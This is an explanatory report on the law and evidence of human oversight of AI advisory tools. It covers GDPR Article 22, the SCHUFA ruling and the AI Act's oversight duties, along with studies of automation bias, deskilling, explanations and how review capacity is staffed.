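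### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, regardless of a tool's risk class under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit would normally qualify. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent are exempt, but all require safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

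Adding a person to the process can take a decision outside Article 22, but not if that person only passes on the computer's answer. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the outcome. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) also notes the need for authority and competence.

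In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the computer and another employed the person who used its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

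The Court disagreed in its judgment in Case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

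A customer's habits can make it false for a supplier to describe its scores as mere input to the customer's decision. The judgment sets no threshold for how often a recipient must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An organisation that uses such scores needs evidence, beyond its rate of agreement with them, that its reviewers examine other information and sometimes reach a different conclusion because of it.

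In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate omnibus on data law. The present wording applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

The United Kingdom has moved further from the original rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, and its new provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

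UK law now generally allows significant automated decisions, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer that can't show meaningful human involvement may therefore be able to keep its system if it adds these safeguards, while an employer in the EU would first have to qualify for one of the three exceptions. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

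The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, advises in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and consider other factors as well as all the available input data. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. The ICO placed this guidance under review when the Act became law.

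### What oversight has to achieve

The AI Act's duties on human oversight will apply later than planned. Leaseurope, the trade body for leasing companies, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attribute the extra burden on companies partly to the late preparation of technical standards. Until December 2027, the duties of an office that scores benefit claimants come mainly from the GDPR and national law.

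Article 14 is addressed to the designer. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some measures will be part of the software, while others will be for the deployer to carry out. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The overseers must be in a position to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

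| Under Article 14(4), an overseer must be able to | For a benefits officer, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the score is unreliable for people with irregular earnings |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that a high score can make innocent details look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of fraud, if it doesn't |
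| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Continuing a payment despite a high score |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspending all scoring while payments continue |

A provider could arguably meet the requirement in the second row by adding a warning to the manual, though experiments are needed to show whether a warning changes anyone's behaviour. The word "effectively" could be read to require more, but Article 14 gives no number. The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to declare its accuracy in the instructions. It has no comparable rule for the *catch rate*, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct.

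For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider two checks disproportionate, which would remove the safeguard from some of the settings where a mistake could do most harm.

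Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A manager who gives the task to a trained officer but reserves every override for herself would break this rule, because the officer lacks authority. Deployers may otherwise organise their staff as they wish, and the Act sets no minimum time for each case.

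They must also follow the provider's instructions and make sure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately.

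An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, so this duty clearly covers advisory tools. Public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private ones must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight.

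The Omnibus weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. It now requires only measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26 still requires training for overseers.

A technical standard, EN 18229-1, is supposed to turn these duties into engineering practice. It was still in development in February 2026, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. It is meant to cover oversight measures in the software and in the deployer's organisation, how they relate to risk management, and what the instructions must say about the skills overseers need. Once the EU publishes the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According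 to Data Protection Report, only three of the supporting standards had reached public enquiry as of May, and EN 18229-1 was not among them, so a supplier that already advertises compliance with it is referring to an unfinished text.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether one arrangement can satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR. The law firm DLA Piper thinks the two laws are converging on the same practical expectations. It cites a 2026 checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The checklist covers training, logs, appeals and the authority to suspend a system. Baum and Laux consider the two requirements structurally different. They think Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can correct the process from outside, whereas people commonly read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring someone in the loop.

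An officer who reads every file and decides for herself probably takes those decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but if nobody has told her where the model is weak, she isn't equipped for the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes. A well-trained supervisor who watches a system stop payments automatically may be very good at finding its faults, but each payment it stops without her is still a solely automated decision. The same training and records can help with both laws, as DLA Piper suggests, though an organisation has to check its compliance with each one separately.

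### One benefit-fraud score under both laws

Suppose a city's welfare office buys a program that gives each claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. The program was trained on old investigations and uses income records, addresses and past claims. When a score exceeds 80, the program recommends suspending payment, and an officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. The supplier describes the program as advisory.

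The program is an AI system under the Act because it infers its scores from data, though a simple rule that flags anyone with two registered addresses might not be. The program is not a safety component of a product, so the office turns to Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A recommendation to suspend payments closely fits that description.

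Having an officer make the decision doesn't change the program's classification. The supplier also can't claim the Article 6(3) exemption on the grounds that the score only prepares the decision, because the program profiles people. The supplier would have a better argument if the score only selected files for routine inspection while payments continued. It could then claim that the tool doesn't assess eligibility and so falls outside Annex III. That claim is open to dispute, particularly if inspections often lead to suspensions, and the office should ask for it in writing.

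Whether the GDPR's Article 22 applies depends on what the officers do. If they suspended 970 of the last 1,000 claimants with high scores but opened the file in only 50 cases, a court that followed SCHUFA would probably find that the score had determined the outcome in most of these cases. A welfare office probably could not rely on consent or contract, so it would need a law that authorises automated suspensions and protects claimants. If officers at a second office with the same program read every file, spoke to the claimant and explained their reasons, their decisions would probably not be solely automated, even if they agreed with the score almost as often.

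The program is therefore high-risk in both offices, but only the first has a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. Both will need to train and empower their officers, inform claimants, keep logs and assess the effects on fundamental rights. If they start using the program after the new rules apply, they must do this from the start. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for older systems whose design has not changed significantly. The GDPR has no such grace period, so the first office needs to change its practice now.

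### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The best-known rule for weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

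The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the United States explained that the word is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It added that the policy does not require manual control, so a commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, even if nobody approves each target. To support that judgment, the directive calls for realistic testing, trained operators and understandable controls. Weapons must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

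Countries have discussed international rules since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been working from a "rolling text", which its chair revises after each round of talks. The May 2025 version uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one that campaigners and many other governments prefer. It also lists ways to secure that control, such as limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. The group works by consensus, so a single objection can still change or remove the phrase before the group reports to a review conference, which it is due to do in November 2026.

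Despite the dispute over "control", both texts allow a person to exercise judgment before an attack instead of at the moment of firing, and neither sets a minimum amount of time or information. The main difference is that the directive binds the US military now, though the department can revise it or grant waivers, whereas the rolling text binds nobody unless governments turn it into an agreement.

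Both also concentrate on autonomous weapons. Software that only recommends targets for an officer to approve is outside that category, even if she approves each one in seconds. Data protection lawyers would ask whether her approval was more than a token gesture, but the answer doesn't affect whether the software counts as an autonomous weapon. Her attacks are still subject to the law of armed conflict, which requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

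## How well people catch wrong AI advice

The AI Act and the GDPR both rely on people to correct a tool when it is wrong. Researchers can measure the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones. They also need the *false override rate*, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. For example, a benefits officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error, but her office would gain nothing from the tool.

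### Heart sounds and a tool that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 people 40 recordings of heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI tool. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were more experienced. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tool was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that it got worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. With each of the last ten sounds, they also showed a trace from a different recording as a further sign that something was wrong.

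The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their own judgment made the results worse. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants caught 58% of the wrong recommendations, which is not much better than guessing. From the second block on, they did better than the tool but worse than participants who answered without it.

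Few participants realised that the tool was failing. Six said afterwards, without being asked, that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. People can evidently correct some errors without noticing that errors have become common. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a malfunction may therefore not learn of it for a long time.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise it. The researchers expected this group to catch more errors, but overall it was no more accurate. In the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap may be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The group that answered first also ended the last block less accurate than its own first answers, because some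 members gave up correct answers. This drop is harder to dismiss than the gap between the groups.

Participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, which also suggests tiredness doesn't explain the decline. But they became less sure of those answers, and their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the tool did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the tool. The setting may have made this worse, since participants could not examine a patient or look at other tests.

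### Wrong flags and missing flags

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites mammography research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Newer experiments show how much the ability to catch wrong advice depends on the reader's experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

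| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. A manager who checked only overall accuracy with a good tool would therefore see little difference between a novice and a veteran, although the veteran is more than twice as likely to catch an error. When the suggestions were incorrect, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong.

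Tools also fail by not flagging something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. The cancers were the same both times, so the drop can't be due to some being harder to see. This is the effect assumed for the operator in the pressure-vessel example. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the size of the drop in ordinary screening is unknown.

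People defer to other people as well as to machines. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases.

### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

LLMs such as ChatGPT give advice in fluent prose, which might make their errors harder to spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a trial of this in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

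*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported that physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average.

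The training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. The trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites separate evidence of harm, from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved without AI.

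### Recruiters and lenders with a biased tool

Advice can also be wrong because it is unfair. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results from the applicants' profiles. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that person had added up more sums or repaid more money.

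A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The instructions told people which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, because professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

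But they did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues without AI, and most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

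Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence that oversight works. These professionals often overruled the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, and its bias still affected whom they chose. The payment scheme may have contributed, because it rewarded picking strong performers but not fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also asked for better guidance on when to override.

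### Beating the person, or the better of the two

"People do better with the tool" can mean that a person using the tool outperforms the same person working alone, or that the two together outperform whichever is better alone. The first comparison matters to a clinic deciding whether to buy a tool for its doctors. The second matters when someone proposes letting the tool decide by itself, or doing without it.

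The main baseline is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Two of the experiments show how this can happen, and a trial of GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, gives a third pattern:

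| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing complex written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, people did better with the AI's help, but the AI alone did better still. The last row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 physicians had either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 scored two points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

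Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the better of the two when the AI was. One likely reason is that a person who knows more than the tool can also tell when to ignore it. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creation. Advisory tools are used for decisions, and organisations usually buy them because they expect the tool to be more accurate than their staff. Combinations did worst under these conditions, compared with the better of the two alone.

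Later research in medicine points the same way. Medical Economics reports a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. However, some evidence contrasts with the GPT-4 result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, where information arrived in stages.

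AI tools that mark a spot for doctors to examine have improved detection. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. Trials of breast screening have also found more cancers with AI support. Sánchez proposes that checking takes little effort in these tasks because the doctor only has to look at the marked spot. Checking a proposed diagnosis requires much of the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but a buyer can easily apply it by timing how long a proper check takes.

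### What happens to unaided skill

If doctors come to depend on the marks, they may find less when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. By Sánchez's account, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about one more patient in every 17.

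The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software or not, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop, such as the season, a general trend or a different mix of patients. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts, and results from experienced doctors in one country may not hold elsewhere.

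Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a machine searching with them. The remedy differs, because lost skill calls for practice, while a lapse in attention might disappear once doctors know they are working alone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since studied the question in a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of experience, which is a better design for answering it. The Polish result at least gives organisations with an advisory tool a good reason to hold the exercises with the tool switched off.

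### Explanations

Highlighting the part of an X-ray that led to an AI model's answer did not clearly help clinicians catch its errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), although many designers expect such explanations to help. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also displayed highlighted images, accuracy was 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the small improvement could have been chance.

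Explanations worked better in experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the way out of a maze with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people followed wrong answers less often when the AI drew its proposed route, because they could quickly see where the route went through a wall. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, draws the same lesson from research at Stanford and adds that users need a reason to scrutinise the output.

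By that standard, most explanations of medical or financial scores are poor. A list of the factors that raised a fraud score takes effort to read and doesn't show whether the claimant committed fraud. Many explanations are also approximations that a second program computes afterwards, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A convincing explanation may only make people trust the prediction more.

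People don't seem to learn to catch a tool's wrong advice by using it repeatedly. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people used a poor algorithm for several rounds, with an explanation of how it worked, and still did not learn to disregard its advice.

### Confidence scores

A tool can display its confidence so that people know which recommendations to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this with people who were predicting whether someone's income was above a certain level. People followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. When the AI's confidence was low, they usually had no better information to use instead. A confidence score can show reviewers which cases are doubtful, but they still need a separate source of information to settle them.

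A newer trial had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, averaged from three LLMs of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

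The researchers tested the two cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The lights may also help less in practice, because the researchers created the errors by altering good advice, and other models may find such errors fairly easy to spot. When an error occurs naturally, models trained on similar text can share it, and all three might then rate the advice green. Still, the rating came from outside the model that gave the advice, so it is more like a second opinion than a confidence score.

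### Judging first, and other prompts to reflect

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this by asking 199 people to change the ingredients of meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than designs that simply showed it with an explanation.

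People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a supplier who chooses a design by user satisfaction would probably drop the most effective one. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Some further evidence supports having people make their own judgment before they see an AI's advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its advice before forming their own view. Physicians did too, and explanations from an LLM had an especially strong effect when they came first.

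The heart-sound trial is the main evidence against having people answer before they see the advice. Part of the difference in results may come from what the studies compared, since Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of prompt and measured them against advice with explanations, while Schlicker and colleagues tested only the order of answer and advice. How far people trust their first answer may also matter. Writing an answer down first stops the tool from influencing it, but people can still abandon it once they see the advice, and someone who has just read that the tool is 96% accurate has an apparently good reason to do so.

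Judging a case before seeing the tool's advice is still worth considering for important decisions, although it takes longer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help preserve diagnostic skill. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment, which an organisation needs to measure how well its reviewers perform.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Researchers have to plant many errors, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to observe a few. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. A good tool might be wrong once in 200 cases, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task like airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People may therefore well catch a smaller share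 of a reliable tool's errors than they do in the laboratory.

Experiments also tend to be short, whereas reliance on a tool can build up over months. Spatola reports that in his research, people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported deliberation. When the tool later made mistakes, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious ones. He also expects time pressure and productivity targets to make checking less likely, and most laboratory tasks have neither.

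In other respects, catching wrong advice is harder in the laboratory than in real work. A doctor in an experiment may have only one recording and a recommendation, while a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reported that a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores, and that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could base their decisions on the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score.

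Failures spread over many cases are much harder for a tool's users to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis-warning model from the software company Epic before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses had been using it routinely, but they saw alerts only one patient at a time and had no list of the patients it had missed.

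## How to set up a review that can overrule the tool

Reviewers need more than permission to disagree with a tool. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues summarise these in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) as *causal power*, having the means to intervene; *epistemic access*, knowing enough to recognise and reduce a risk; *self-control*, being in charge of one's own actions and not, for example, exhausted or drunk; and *fitting intentions*, wanting to do the job properly.

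### What to provide and what to check

For the welfare office with the fraud score, the conditions could translate into the following:

| Condition | What a manager can provide | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | A "reject" button that keeps the payment going, which officers may use without asking a supervisor | The last 20 overrides, and whether the claimant's payment continued in each case |
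| Access to what she needs to judge | The whole file, a source the score did not use, and a list of the tool's known weaknesses | Logs that show which documents officers opened before they decided |
| Self-control | Enough minutes for each case, breaks, and no other duties during reviews | Cases per officer per day, compared with the time a proper check takes |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and appraisals that do not reward speed or agreement | Bonus rules, managers' instructions, and what happened to officers who often overrode the score |

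People can have formal authority to overrule a tool but little practical ability to do so, and an auditor who reads only the official procedure may miss this. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to override it. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

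Information can also fail to reach a reviewer in several ways. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Suppose a claimant's bank statement shows that a large deposit was a loan from her sister. The office may never have asked for the statement, in which case it needs a new document request. It may keep the statement on a page that officers seldom open, in which case it needs a better screen. Or an officer may read the statement and mistake the loan for undeclared wages, in which case the remedy is better training. An auditor therefore needs to find out which of these happened.

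The EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with *agency*, the ability to override the system when appropriate. Both versions are useful, because an officer may be too tired to see that she should override the tool, even with her manager's full support, or may be well rested but afraid to override it. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override because the recommendation may turn out to be right. If an officer keeps paying someone who later proves to be a fraudster, the mistake is visibly hers, but if she wrongly stops a payment, she can blame the tool's score. Managers can reduce this imbalance by treating both mistakes alike in appraisals.

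The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as its example of wrong intentions. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. In the EDPS's view, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets were based on the number of notices issued. More training would not have solved this, because the staff were doing what their managers wanted.

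The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the tool's failures and on which kind of mistake does more harm. It also discusses having a second person review important decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can judge the case separately without knowing the other's view. Judging separately takes more work if both must read the whole case, but it prevents the second reviewer from deferring to the first.

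People who review single cases can't find every kind of fault, however good their working conditions are. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish three layers of oversight. A real-time overseer corrects individual outputs, a systemic overseer looks for patterns across many cases, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Noticing that Epic's sepsis model missed patients was mainly a task for the systemic overseer. For each layer, Gaube and colleagues provide a template in which the organisation records who monitors what and how often, how they decide, and what they can do about a problem. When they tried the template on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These trials show that people can fill in the template and learn from it, but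 not that it helps them catch more errors.

### How much time a real check takes

An auditor can calculate whether reviewers have enough time for each case. A reviewer who works seven hours a day without interruption has 8.4 minutes per case if she handles 50 a day, but only about 50 seconds if she handles 500. Suppose a real check takes six minutes on average, because she has to read the file, compare it with bank statements and sometimes phone the claimant. She can then check 70 cases a day, so an office with 500 cases a day needs eight reviewers.

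The office needs at least eight officers. If breaks, meetings and record-keeping take up a fifth of the day, each officer can check only 56 cases, and the office needs nine. If two officers judge every case separately, it needs 18. Overrides may take longer than approvals because officers have to explain them. If an approval takes six minutes and an override 15, an officer who overrides ten recommendations in a 420-minute day completes 55 cases, while one who approves everything completes 70. A manager who compares only their totals will think the first officer is slow.

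The office has to measure the six minutes, because people tend to guess a figure that fits the budget. It could time experienced officers deciding a few dozen ordinary cases from the file without seeing the score. Timing officers who already use the tool would show only how long they take now, which may be too short. The time needed also depends on the decision. As the EDPS points out, it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

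People who don't have enough time may still try to check everything. Faas and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for borderline grades, or for points that the AI was likely to have awarded wrongly. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. An organisation that can't check everything should therefore decide in advance how reviewers will choose what to check.

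### Which cases to check

Suppose the welfare office can afford only one reviewer, who can check 70 of the 500 suspensions the tool recommends each day. Suppose also that 25 of the 500 are wrong, and that 15 of those are among the 70 to which the tool assigns the lowest confidence.

| How the office chooses 70 cases | Wrong recommendations among them | What the reviewer will not see |
|---|---|---|
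| At random | 3 or 4 on average | Most errors, including some of the most harmful |
| By stakes, such as families with no other income | 3 or 4, if errors are equally common in these cases | Smaller losses, even if they affect many people |
| By the tool's uncertainty | 15 | The 10 errors about which the tool was more confident |

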